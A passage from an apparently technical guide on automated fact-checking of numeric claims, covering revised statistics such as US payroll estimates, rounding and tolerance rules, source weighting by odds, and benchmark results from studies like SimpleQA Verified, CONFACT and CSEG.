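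| "Employers added 29,000 jobs in September" (undated) | Wrong, with a note | It matches only the first estimate |

The fourth claim is easy to get wrong. The EconoTimes article compares 3,000 with "60,000 previously", and a verifier that read only this article might mistake the previous estimate for the first one. The verifier has to find the first release to check what someone first reported.

For the undated claim, the verifier should look for the date of writing. If the sentence comes from an article published in early October 2026, the writer accurately gave the only estimate available, and the verdict should say that the figure was right when written but has since changed. If the verifier can't find a date, the natural reading is the most recent September and the current estimate, and the note should explain where 29,000 came from. Conflict is the wrong verdict for all of these claims,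 even if hundreds of pages still give the old number, because those pages share an evidence root whose publisher has replaced the figure.

Revisions can also change the answer to a yes-or-no question. The estimate for June 2025 went from +147,000 to +14,000 and then to −13,000, so the first two releases supported the claim that employers added jobs that month, but the third did not. The EconoTimes headline also uses the number 147,000, but for the combined gain in September and October 2026. A verifier that matched numbers without checking the period could cite that article to support a claim about June 2025.

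Even a third estimate may be out of date. For January 2024, the first three estimates of job growth were 353,000, 229,000 and 256,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then cut the figure to 119,000 in its annual revision. *130,000 jobs added in January while labor revisions cut hundreds of thousands* (PBS News, 2026) reports that revisions in February 2026 lowered the estimate of job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In the Cleveland Fed's data for 1980 to 2025, a quarter of the monthly figures ended up at least 59,000 below their third estimate, and another quarter at least 57,000 above it. A verifier that finds a third estimate in an archive should still check the current series.

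### When to take the newest figure

The rule "take the newest" gives the right answer for the official September figure. It works when the claim concerns the present or a publisher's current estimate, the documents use the same definition, and the newest value really is new. Even then, language models sometimes fail to apply it.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They gave models the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the most current information. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, answered 93% of the questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4% to 15%.

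The order of the passages also mattered. Llama did better when the newest passage came first (88%) than when it came last (74%). The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the newest passage first (41%) than with it last (62%). Sorting documents by date therefore does not reliably make a model use the latest one.

Preferring recent pages during the search also has a drawback, because it can remove evidence the verifier needs along with the outdated pages. Without this preference, the top five results in Ouyang and colleagues' search engine included an outdated page for 88% of the questions and a correct, current page for 87%. When they ranked older pages lower, the share with an outdated page fell to 50%, but the share with a correct one also fell, to 70%.

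Search engines that compare texts by meaning have particular trouble telling versions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that if a company changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are about equally similar to a question about the policy. It also cites VersionRAG, an earlier system that records how the versions of a document relate to each other. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval. Where such a record exists, it is better than a page date because it shows which text replaced which.

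*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that models given retrieved documents about changing facts sometimes did worse than models relying on memory alone.

Tests in which the misleading pages are mainly outdated make "take the newest" look better than it is. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in HoH and another benchmark were older than the correct ones, so choosing the newest was enough. They then built a test of 144 questions with other kinds of misleading pages and a roughly similar amount of text. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026.

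| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only those with the answer | 70.8% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| Plus old claims with new dates and invented facts | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Pages on a slightly different question can be mistaken for updates because they are often newer. In the Album of the Year example, a 2026 page describes Taylor Swift as having the most wins among artists. This doesn't update the tie between Coyne and Ghenea, because neither of them won as an artist. Comparing the definitions first would have excluded the page.

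Old claims with new dates are harder to catch, because the qualifiers may all seem to match. Hu and colleagues created such claims by changing the publication dates of outdated pages, to imitate websites that republish old news. Their results don't separate the effect of these pages from the effect of the invented facts. But in another test, swapping the dates of outdated and correct documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, so models rely on dates that may be false. The verifier should use the date of the value rather than the date of the page. If an article from December repeats a number from an October release, the number dates from October. If the article names no source, its own date is weak evidence that the number is current.

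The rule is also weaker for preliminary figures. Since 2003, the average gap between the first and third payroll estimates has been 51,000 jobs, and between the second and third 34,000, so the newer estimate is usually closer. But in 11 of the 33 months from 2023 to 2025 for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists all three, the second estimate was further from the third than the first was. September 2026 followed the same pattern, since 29,000 was closer to 3,000 than 60,000 was. The newest release still gives the official estimate, but it is less certain to be the best guide to how many jobs employers added, particularly when a preliminary number from one source conflicts with a final number from another.

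A written list of qualifiers might not prevent most of these errors. In the nearest test so far, Hu and colleagues had models extract the candidate answer from each document, along with its evidence and any date and source, and then compare the records. On the mix of outdated pages and pages about a slightly different question, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.9% with this method and 55.6% without it, a difference of about two questions. Two other models did worse with the method, one slightly and one clearly. As described, the records had no field for place or definition, which often distinguished the wrong pages from the right ones. The full checklist might do better, but it has not been tested.

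Having a model judge each document for relevance, fit with the question and reliability gave mixed results. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% when the documents included redated and invented claims, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%. A weak model can evidently discard the correct document. It is safer to keep the documents the verifier sets aside, and record the reason, so that a later step can restore them.

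### When the claim leaves out the qualifier

Many claims don't specify a version, a definition or a date. The verifier can then use the ordinary reading, accept any variant that fits, or answer Conflict.

The ordinary reading of a claim is often the intended one because people write to be understood. Someone who gives the height of Everest means the height to the top of the snow, and a journalist who reports the monthly job numbers means the seasonally adjusted ones. But the ordinary reading varies with the audience. A gallon in a British car magazine is larger than one in an American magazine, and a verifier that misses this will give a wrong verdict with high confidence. The verifier should therefore take the reading from the claim's context where it can, and state which reading it used.

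Accepting any variant is fairer when none of them is standard. A German customer who writes that the Merle 14 weighs 1.31 kg has made no mistake, and it would be odd to answer Wrong because the American version is lighter. But under this policy "weighs 1.24 kg" and "weighs 1.31 kg" are both Right, and the more versions a product has, the more claims about it count as Right. Advertisers could quote the most flattering figure without saying which version it describes. The policy also shouldn't extend to superseded values, or all three estimates for September 2026 would count as Right.

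The argument for Conflict is mostly practical. The reader learns that there is no simple answer, and a system with only a few verdicts may have no other verdict that fits. However, answering Conflict would suggest that the maker and the shop disagree about the laptop, when they agree about both versions. It would also lead the reader to decide which source to trust, when they need to know which version they have.

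A verifier can often avoid the choice by testing the claim against every plausible reading. For example, "The Merle 14 weighs less than 1.5 kg" is Right for all the versions found, and "it weighs 900 grams" is Wrong for all of them. If the readings give different verdicts, the verifier should use the ordinary reading if there is one. Otherwise, it should give a verdict for each reading, as it would for the type of disagreement that Cattan and colleagues call complementary information. If the system allows only one label, Not enough evidence is more accurate than Conflict, because the verifier lacks information about which version the claim concerns.

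Conflict is a reasonable answer when credible sources disagree about the definition itself. In 2009, it would have suited the claim that Everest's official height was 8,848 metres, because China and Nepal had not yet agreed whether to include the snow.

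## Rounding, precision and tolerance

The values that remain after the first two checks describe the same thing on the same date, as far as the documents show. They may still differ because one writer kept more digits than another. Rounding caused some of the false alarms in the Wikipedia study, although simple arithmetic is usually enough to detect it.

### Stated precision as an interval

A rounded number stands for a range of values. If a source gives a value *v* to the nearest unit *u*, the unrounded value lies between *v* − *u*/2 and *v* + *u*/2. "8 million" has a unit of one million, so it stands for anything from 7.5 to 8.5 million. Two sources agree if their ranges overlap, which happens when the values differ by less than half the sum of the units:

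|*v*₁ − *v*₂| < (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2

Suppose three sources give the population of a region as 8 million, 7,528,396 and 7.4 million. Two figures agree if they differ by no more than half the sum of the units they are rounded to. For 8 million and 7,528,396, that limit is just over 500,000 and the difference is 471,604, so they agree. For 8 million and 7.4 million, the limit is 550,000 and the difference is 600,000, so no population rounds to both and the figures disagree.

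Rounding twice can produce a figure that fails this test. If one writer rounds 7,460,000 to 7.5 million and another rounds that to 8 million, the result disagrees with the original count. A verifier that can trace the copying should go back to the original.

It is not always obvious what unit a number was rounded to. "8,000,000" could be exact or rounded, but an exact count ends in six zeros only about once in a million, so rounding is much more likely. A single zero is weak evidence of rounding, because about one exact count in ten ends in zero by chance. Some round numbers are also exact, such as a prize of $1,000,000. Other figures in the same table often show which unit the writer rounded to.

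Two sources can agree without both supporting the same claim. The count of 7,528,396 supports the claim that the region has 8 million people, because it rounds to 8 million. But a source that gives 8 million is only compatible with the claim that the region has 7,528,396 people, since 7.9 million would fit that source equally well. If that is the only source, the verdict should be Not enough evidence.

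### Truncated figures and words such as "about"

Some writers drop digits instead of rounding. A truncated value *v* stands for the range from *v* to *v* + *u*. Ages work this way, since a person is 34 until the day they turn 35. The population of 7,528,396 becomes 8 million when rounded and 7 million when truncated, so two careful writers with the same census table can differ by one unit. This may explain some of the off-by-one contradictions in Wikipedia.

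A verifier still needs some sign that the source truncates its figures, such as other truncated figures in the same document. Otherwise it would accept 8,848 metres as Everest's 8,848.86 truncated, when 8,848 comes from an older survey.

Words can also change the range:

- "About 8 million" confirms that the writer rounded, so the range of 7.5 to 8.5 million is a reasonable reading.
- "Over 8 million" sets a lower limit. A count of 7,960,000 makes it Wrong, even though the difference is only half a percent, because the limit is the point of the claim.
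- "Nearly 8 million" sets an upper limit and also implies a value close to it. It fits 7.9 million but not 8.05 million, and 7,528,396 would be a stretch.

"Over 8 million" is literally true when the actual figure is 50 million, but most readers would expect a number below 9 million. The verdict should be Right, with a note giving the actual figure.

### SimpleQA Verified

To build *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had to decide how close two numbers must be to match, both when comparing sources and when grading answers. They started from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, which tests what language models remember without a search tool. They removed near-duplicates, respected websites' crawling preferences and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then looked for sources that disagreed, using several search-equipped models and the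 pages cited in the original set.

SimpleQA Verified removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to more than one answer, and corrected others where possible. It kept a numeric question only if every source came within 5% of SimpleQA's answer, then rewrote numeric answers to include an accepted range. The table shows how each step affected the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. F1 here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

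| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison of sources | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| After removing non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| After removing numeric questions outside the 5% margin | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| After rewriting numeric answers as ranges | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| After removing questions that all the leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6% |

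The comparison of sources removed 145 questions, or 12%. That probably overstates how common such problems are, because Haas and colleagues had earlier favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty or disputed reference answer makes that outcome more likely.

Rewriting the answers as ranges raised the score by 1.9 points without changing a single question. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so this corresponds to roughly 20 answers that went from incorrect to correct. The original grading instructions required a number to be "correct to the last significant figure in the gold answer", where the gold answer is the reference. Haas and colleagues dropped that rule and chose a range for each question, guided by the type and size of the quantity:

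| Type of answer | Margin | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts up to 50, and inherently exact quantities | Exact match | 89 |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Identifiers, codes and data errors | Excluded | 16 |

Accepting any answer within a range around the reference is sensible for testing memory, where a near miss deserves some credit. It is less suitable for deciding whether two sources agree, because several of the accepted differences have nothing to do with rounding. One question is how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model's answer of 8,333 counts as correct because the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. Both numbers look like exact counts, so at least one of them is wrong or describes something else.

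Another question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet the accepted range is more than 211,000 visitors wide. In a third example, the reference gives a chief justice's tenure as 1 year and 161 days, and a model gives 1 year and 162 days. Both counts fit the dates in the model's answer, because only the longer one includes the last day. A verifier should find this difference of definition in its first check.

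The two margins can also conflict. A quantity of 1,000 could stay in the set even if one source gave 1,040, but a model that repeated that figure would get no credit under a 1% margin. Haas and colleagues may have avoided this by setting some ranges individually. For the length of a 1989 cycle race, they accept 103 to 107 km, nearly 2% either side of the 105 km reference.

A strict percentage tolerance can also reject figures that agree. According to the reference answer, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. A model answered three stars a minute, or 180 an hour. The original grader was inconsistent on this pattern, among others, when Haas and colleagues ran it ten times on the same answer. The two figures are 10% apart, but they agree because "three a minute" covers 2.5 to 3.5 a minute, or 150 to 210 an hour, which includes 200. A verifier that converts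 units has to convert the whole range that a rounded figure covers.

### The same rounding under different rules

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the factual statements in reports written by search agents. It instructs the checking model to treat any discrepancy between two numbers as an error if they have the same number of digits, and to accept rounding if they don't. So 100 and 110 disagree, while 100.1 and 100 agree. This is close to the interval rule, but counting digits isn't quite the right test. Read literally, the instruction makes 99.6 and 100 disagree because both have three digits, even though 99.6 rounds to 100. It also makes 7,528,396 agree with "8 million" but not with "8,000,000".

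*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long data-analysis sessions and allows no rounding unless an answer has an explicit tolerance. Its grader ignores trailing zeros, so 25.7600 matches 25.76, but it marks 0.12 wrong if the reference is 0.125. The benchmark permits tolerances when a task involves training a model, since training can give slightly different results each time.

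Exact matching makes more sense there than in fact-checking, because the agent and the reference solution work from the same files, and a small difference may reveal a mistake in the code. But the difference can also come from rounding. Python's standard rounding function returns 0.12 for 0.125, because it rounds ties to the nearest even digit. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 93% of 450 answers, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement shows that the grader applied the rule consistently, not that the rule is right.

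*SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) builds tables of evidence from large collections of documents. One of its grading prompts counts "rounding errors" as incorrect but accepts a fraction or percentage in place of a decimal. The prompt doesn't specify whether a correctly rounded answer with fewer digits counts as an error. When the system merges records, it correctly treats "5M" and "5000000" as two formats for one value. But if it then stores only 5000000, it loses the fact that the number was rounded to the nearest million, and a later comparison with 5,132,000 may look like a contradiction. A verifier should store the rounding unit, here one million, with the value.

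The next table applies these rules, a flat 5% margin and the original SimpleQA rule to three pairs of numbers, with the reference first.

| Rule | 100.1 and 100 | 7,528,396 and "8 million" | 8,282 and 8,333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping intervals | agree | agree | disagree |
| Flat 5% | agree | disagree | agree |
| Last significant figure, original SimpleQA | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Accepted range, Haas and colleagues | agree | disagree | agree |
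| Rounding if digit counts differ, Han and colleagues | agree | agree | disagree |
| Exact match, Xu and colleagues | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| No rounding errors, Joshi and colleagues | unclear | unclear | disagree |

The percentage margins reject a correctly rounded population and accept two incompatible counts because they measure only how far apart two numbers are, not how precisely each was stated. The rounded population, "8 million", is 6.3% above 7,528,396, while the count of 8,333 is only 0.6% above 8,282.

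### Why no single percentage works

A percentage also means different things for different quantities, as a 5% margin shows.

| Reference value | Accepted at 5% | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The year 1945 | 1848 to 2042 | Almost any modern date agrees |
| 20 °C | 19 to 21 °C | In Fahrenheit, the same rule accepts 18.1 to 21.9 °C |
| 0 °C | Only 0 °C | There is no margin at all |
| 193 UN members | 184 to 202 | Every total since the end of 1993 agrees |
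| 51% of the vote | 48.5% to 53.5% | A majority agrees with a minority |

A percentage tolerance doesn't work for years or temperatures because their zero points are conventions, so a percentage of the value has no physical meaning. Longitude has the same problem. Haas and colleagues give coordinates a margin of about 1%, which for Lilongwe would be about 36 km in each direction. The range they give is less than 5 km wide in total, so they evidently didn't apply the percentage mechanically.

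A margin of error doesn't work for the number of UN members, because there is an official list and every other number is wrong. Setting the margin by the size of the number doesn't solve this. The number 193 falls between 51 and 10,000, so a 1% margin would accept 192 and 194 unless the grader recognised the count as exact. The margin would also jump at the threshold, from about 100 for a count of 9,999 to about 500 for a count of 10,001.

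A 5% tolerance is also ambiguous for vote shares. Five percent of 51% is about 2.5 percentage points, but whoever set the tolerance might have meant five points.

### When the verdict depends on the reference

Agreement within a percentage tolerance is not transitive, so A can agree with B, and B with C, while A and C disagree. At 5%, 100 agrees with 104 and 104 agrees with 108, but 100 doesn't agree with 108. Suppose three sources give these three values. If the claim is 104, every source supports it and the verdict is Right. If the claim is 100, two sources support it and one contradicts it, so a verifier might answer Conflict on the same evidence.

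The choice of reference matters even with two numbers. The difference between 95 and 100 is 5% of 100 but 5.3% of 95, so under a 5% tolerance they agree only if 100 is the reference. SimpleQA Verified compared each source with SimpleQA's answer. A question with a reference answer of 100 could therefore stay in the set when one source gave 95 and another 105, although those sources are about 10% apart.

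Two sources can each agree with a third and still disagree with each other. For example, "8 million" agrees with both 7,528,396 and 8.4 million, but those two disagree. The verifier can avoid this problem by comparing the sources as a group before looking at the claim. They all agree only if their intervals share a common range, that is, if the largest lower end is below the smallest upper end. Here the largest lower end is 8.35 million and the smallest upper end is about 7.53 million, so the group disagrees, whichever source the verifier read first. Where a percentage is unavoidable, the equivalent test compares the smallest value with the largest and uses a consistent divisor, either always the smallest or always the largest.

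If the sources all agree, the verifier can compare the claim with their common range. If they don't, a vague source shouldn't count as support for either side. For example, "8 million" fits both 7,528,396 and 8.4 million, since both round to it.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance that is too wide can hide a real change. The February 2026 revision cut the estimate of US job growth in 2025 by 403,000, more than two-thirds of the original figure. But that is only about 0.25% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, so a verifier that compared total employment before and after the revision with a 1% tolerance would find no difference. The cycle race may be a similar case. The answer of 103 km came with the explanation that the organisers had shortened the course because of extreme heat. If that is true, a tolerance that treats 103 and 105 km as the same distance would hide the change, and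 a claim might be about that change.

A tolerance that is too narrow produces false Conflict verdicts. If a newspaper gives the region's population as 7.5 million and the census office gives 7,528,396, exact matching reports a conflict even though the newspaper only rounded the figure. The more sources the verifier reads, the more likely it is to find one that rounded differently.

Subtracting rounded figures needs particular care. If a population goes from 7.5 million to 7.6 million, the growth could be anything from almost nothing to almost 200,000, because each figure could be off by up to 50,000. A source that gives the growth as 160,000 doesn't contradict those totals, even though it is 60% higher than the 100,000 difference between them.

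The defaults below start from the interval rule and add a margin only where measurements naturally vary. The exact margins are judgement calls, and a publisher's stated precision should override them.

| Type of quantity | Default for agreement |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, codes and version numbers | Exact match |
| Counts with an official list, such as UN members or goals in a match | Exact match |
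| Dates and years | Match at the coarser precision, so "1912" agrees with "10 April 1912" |
| Ages and other completed periods | Truncated range, from *v* to *v* + *u* |
| Populations, visitor numbers and sums of money | Overlapping intervals |
| Vote shares and other percentages | Overlapping intervals in percentage points, and the same side of any threshold that matters |
| Changes, such as monthly job growth | Overlapping intervals for the change itself, not for the totals |
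| Temperatures | Overlapping intervals, plus a fixed number of degrees if the instruments differ |
| Coordinates | A fixed distance suited to the size of the place |
| Weights, lengths and durations that different people measured | Overlapping intervals, plus the stated measurement error or about 2% |
| Survey estimates | The publisher's margin of error |

The interval rule can be too generous for numbers with a single significant digit. Rounding to the nearest hundred thousand allows an error of about 6% for "900,000" but 50% for "100,000". Writers rarely round 140,000 down to 100,000, so when the only significant digit is 1, a verifier should assume a unit ten times smaller and read "100,000" as 95,000 to 105,000. Haas and colleagues give the example of a paper with 120,000 citations, for which they count the answer "around 100k" as neither confirming nor contradicting the reference. Their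 caution is reasonable because "around" allows for a somewhat wider range.

These defaults also resolve the discrepancy between the two weights given for the Merle 14, the invented laptop. The shop's 1.31 kg and the magazine's 1.33 kg are both given to the nearest 10 grams, so rounding can't explain the 20-gram difference. But one weight is rated and the other measured, and the difference of about 1.5% is within the margin for separate measurements, so the two sources agree.

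## Weighing the sources that still disagree

If documents still disagree after the first three checks, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the verifier has to judge whether the evidence shows which. Without this step, a conspiracy website counts as much as a national statistics office. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, ConflictScore, treats all documents equally, so it can't distinguish a conflict between credible sources from one that an unreliable source creates.

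### What can break a tie

Five things can give a verifier good reason to prefer one source:

- Authority on this particular fact. An airline is the best source for when its own flight landed, but it has no special standing on the population of the city where it landed.
- Closeness to the original measurement. A census table is better evidence than a newspaper article that quotes it, because each retelling is another chance for a mistake.
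- Independence. Two teams that counted separately provide more evidence than two websites that copied one count.
- Internal consistency. A report deserves less weight if its regional figures don't add up to its national total.
- An explanation of the other source's error. A mix-up with his year of birth probably explains why a Wikipedia table dates François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title to 1492.

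The number of pages, the confidence of the writing and the position in the search results do not count when weighing sources. An explanation for the disagreement also needs some evidence. A typing error could explain any wrong number, but a mix-up with the birth year would produce only 1492.

### The odds calculation

A short calculation shows how much these reasons are worth. Suppose the claim is that an invented bridge opened in 1931. Before reading anything, the verifier considers it equally likely to be true or false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to confirm the claim if it is true as if it is false. Its confirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 9, and its denial divides them by 9. For a source with accuracy *a*, the factor is *a*/(1 − *a*), and

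odds = prior odds × (factors of the sources in favour) / (factors of the sources against)

Odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a probability of *x*/(1 + *x*).

| Sources | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One for and one against, each 90% accurate | 9 / 9 = 1 | 50% |
| Two independent sources for and one against, each 90% accurate | 9 × 9 / 9 = 9 | 90% |
| The same, but the two in favour are copies of one root | 9 / 9 = 1 | 50% |
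| A 95% source for and an 80% source against | 19 / 4 = 4.75 | about 83% |

A verifier that only counts pages can't tell the second case from the third. There are also cases in between. If one of the two supporting sources copies from the other 50% of the time and checks independently otherwise, the result is 63%. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the result from 90% to 83%.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and real documents often break them.

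The prior odds may not be even, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look suspicious. If 80% of the claims in a set are false, a claim with one source on each side has a 20% probability of being true, and a claim with two sources for it and one against has a 69% probability.

An average accuracy can also mislead, because sources make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Suppose every source is always right on the easy half of the questions and right 80% of the time on the hard half. Each is 90% accurate overall, but they disagree only on hard questions. When two sources agree against a third, the chance that the two are right is therefore 80% rather than 90%.

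A source may provide stronger evidence when it confirms a claim than when it denies one. If a database lists 60% of recalled products and wrongly lists 1% of products that were never recalled, an entry multiplies the odds of a recall by 60, while a missing entry divides them by only about 2.5.

Finally, the simple version allows only two answers, while a bridge could have opened in any of several years. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general rule. When a source with reliability *r* reports the value *v*, the odds of *v* over another value *y* should be multiplied by

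*r* / ((1 − *r*) × *e*)

where *e* is the probability that the source, if it is wrong and the truth is *y*, would report exactly *v*. With a yes/no question, *e* is 1 and the factor is the same as before. With ten possible years and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, *e* is 1/9 and the factor rises from 9 to 81. Two independent sources for 1931 against one for 1932 then give about 98.7%, because two sources seldom hit on the same wrong year by chance.

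Mistakes are rarely spread evenly, though. If writers often confuse the planned opening date with the actual one, several of them can independently give the same wrong year, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the year is right.

The same rule shows how much weight to give an explanation of an error. Suppose the article that gives 1515 for François's title and the table that gives 1492 are equally reliable. Suppose also that a fifth of the wrong dates in such tables are birth years, while a wrong date in the article would be 1515 only one time in fifty. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of 1515, a probability of 91%.

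Most of these numbers are estimates, so the verifier should try a range of values. If the source estimated to be 95% accurate is actually 90% accurate, and the one estimated at 80% is actually 85%, the probability that the first source is right falls from 83% to 61%.

Doing this arithmetic in code is also safer than leaving it to the language model. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that models systematically departed from the rule. On arithmetic problems, for example, they gave their own initial leaning only 20% to 65% of the weight it should have had. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. A language model can list the sources and estimate their accuracy, and a few lines of code can combine the estimates.

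### False corroboration

The independence of the sources matters most in the calculation, and search assistants often misjudge it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audits 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. An automatic checker had already graded every answer correct. The audit method, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), puts each answer through a six-layer decision tree and stops at the first layer the answer fails.

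| Layer | What it checks | Answers that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites a relevant document that exists | 23 (9.0%) |
| 2 | At least two cited documents support the claim | 4 (1.6%) |
| 3 | Those documents have at least two evidence roots | 85 (33.2%) |
| 4 | If the documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it | 32 (12.5%) |
| 5 | The answer summarises agreement accurately, or names the sources on each side of a conflict | 25 (9.8%) |
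| 6 | The answer weighs authority, recency and internal consistency | 2 (0.8%) |
| None | The answer passed every layer it reached | 85 (33.2%) |

A third of the answers therefore cited several pages that all came from one original source, which Zhao and colleagues call false corroboration. A check that only tests whether each citation supports the claim would pass all of these answers.

Overall, 12.5% of answers ignored a conflict between sources, but this understates the problem because the total includes 112 answers that failed before reaching the fourth layer. Of the 144 that reached it, 22% ignored a conflict. Only about 54 of those 144 had conflicting sources, so the assistant missed the conflict in roughly three in five of these. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

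In the third layer, the judge must trace each document's support for the claim to its original source, or root. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release share a root, as do several channels of one organisation. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as different roots, even if they concern the same event. A summary of what "multiple outlets report" adds no root. Signs of a shared root include near-identical wording, the same specific figures or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP".

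Identical figures are the weakest of these signs of copying, since two careful sources should both give the right number. A shared mistake is much better evidence. Looking for copying is worth the effort. In Li and colleagues' flight data, the most common value became more accurate once they kept one site from each copying group.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to apply the tree. Their best 4-billion-parameter model gave the correct final label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. They then used it as a reward model to score Qwen3-8B's answers while Qwen3-8B was trained to write answers from a fixed set of documents. An independent judge labelled Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training. The label is the number of the first layer the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every layer.

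| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2, one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4, conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5, poor summary or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| 6, poor weighing | 20 | 33 |
| 7, full pass | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of full passes doubled from 4.9% to 9.8%. But much of the improvement came from the model learning to cite documents at all. Among the answers that reached the fourth layer, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. Some of the answers with label 3 could not have done better, because the documents had only one root and the model wasn't allowed to search again. The experiment shows that the model used evidence better, but not that its answers were more often correct, because the reward didn't depend on whether they were true.

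### Telling the verifier who published what

The odds calculation needs an accuracy for each source, and there are several ways to give a verifier that kind of information. Ge, Wu and colleagues compared some of them on a dataset called CONFACT (*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, 2025). They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, turned each into a yes/no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

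One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency reported this, but the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "fake" and planned to take legal action. The BBC is more reliable in general, and its report quotes Pogba, who would know whether he had retired.

Information about the publishers came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Annotators were a poor substitute because, although they rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, they also trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable.

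Three language models then answered the questions. The table gives macro-F1 on the 287 confirmed conflicts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no credibility information | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Pages from unreliable sources removed | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Credibility score added to the search ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Direct answer, with a description of each source | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
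| Step-by-step reasoning, no descriptions | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with descriptions | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Giving the model a description of each source as it wrote its answer worked best. Removing pages made almost no difference, and changing the search ranking made every model perform worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score loses much of the information in a written description, and that the most credible page is not always the most relevant. Removing unreliable pages can also remove the context that shows why a claim is false.

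The gains are modest, and with 287 claims, some of the smaller ones could be due to chance. Descriptions lowered the scores of Qwen2 and Mistral when the prompt included an instruction to disregard unreliable sources. Descriptions written by a language model for unrated publishers brought no clear advantage. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may use the information better.

Majority voting among the retrieved passages did badly despite its high accuracy. All three models reached 82.9% accuracy, but answering No to every question would have scored 82.2%, and their macro-F1 was only 49.1.

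Every CONFACT claim has a yes-or-no answer from a fact-checker, so the dataset can test whether a verifier picks the right answer when sources disagree, but not whether it answers Conflict when it should.

### When search collections disagree

A verifier can also search several collections separately and compare the verdicts. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) did this with Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical research) and Google. They searched for each claim and its negation so that the results would include evidence against the claim. Five language models then each gave a verdict based on each collection alone and on all three together. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

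| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, scientific claims | 42% | 59% | 58% | 60% |
| AVeriTeC, claims that fact-checkers had examined | 31% | 23% | 43% | 48% |
| PubHealth, health claims | 31% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| LIAR, US political statements | 23% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Merging the collections clearly helped only on AVeriTeC. The SciFact figures for single collections come from searches without the negated claim, and when it was added, PubMed alone also reached 60%. On LIAR, merging made all five models worse, probably because Wikipedia and PubMed contain little about politicians' recent statements and their passages displaced better ones. Google may also have returned the fact-checkers' own articles about some of these claims. Those articles would rest on the same evidence as the answer key and so inflate Google's results.

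Biswas and Uzuner also looked at the probability each model gave its chosen verdict. It was highest when all three collections led to the same verdict, lower when two did, and lowest when none matched. Disagreement between collections is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check, but it isn't enough for a Conflict verdict, because one collection may have nothing on the subject. The probabilities also vary in scale between models, so a low value for one may be normal for another.

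### Which sources language models favour

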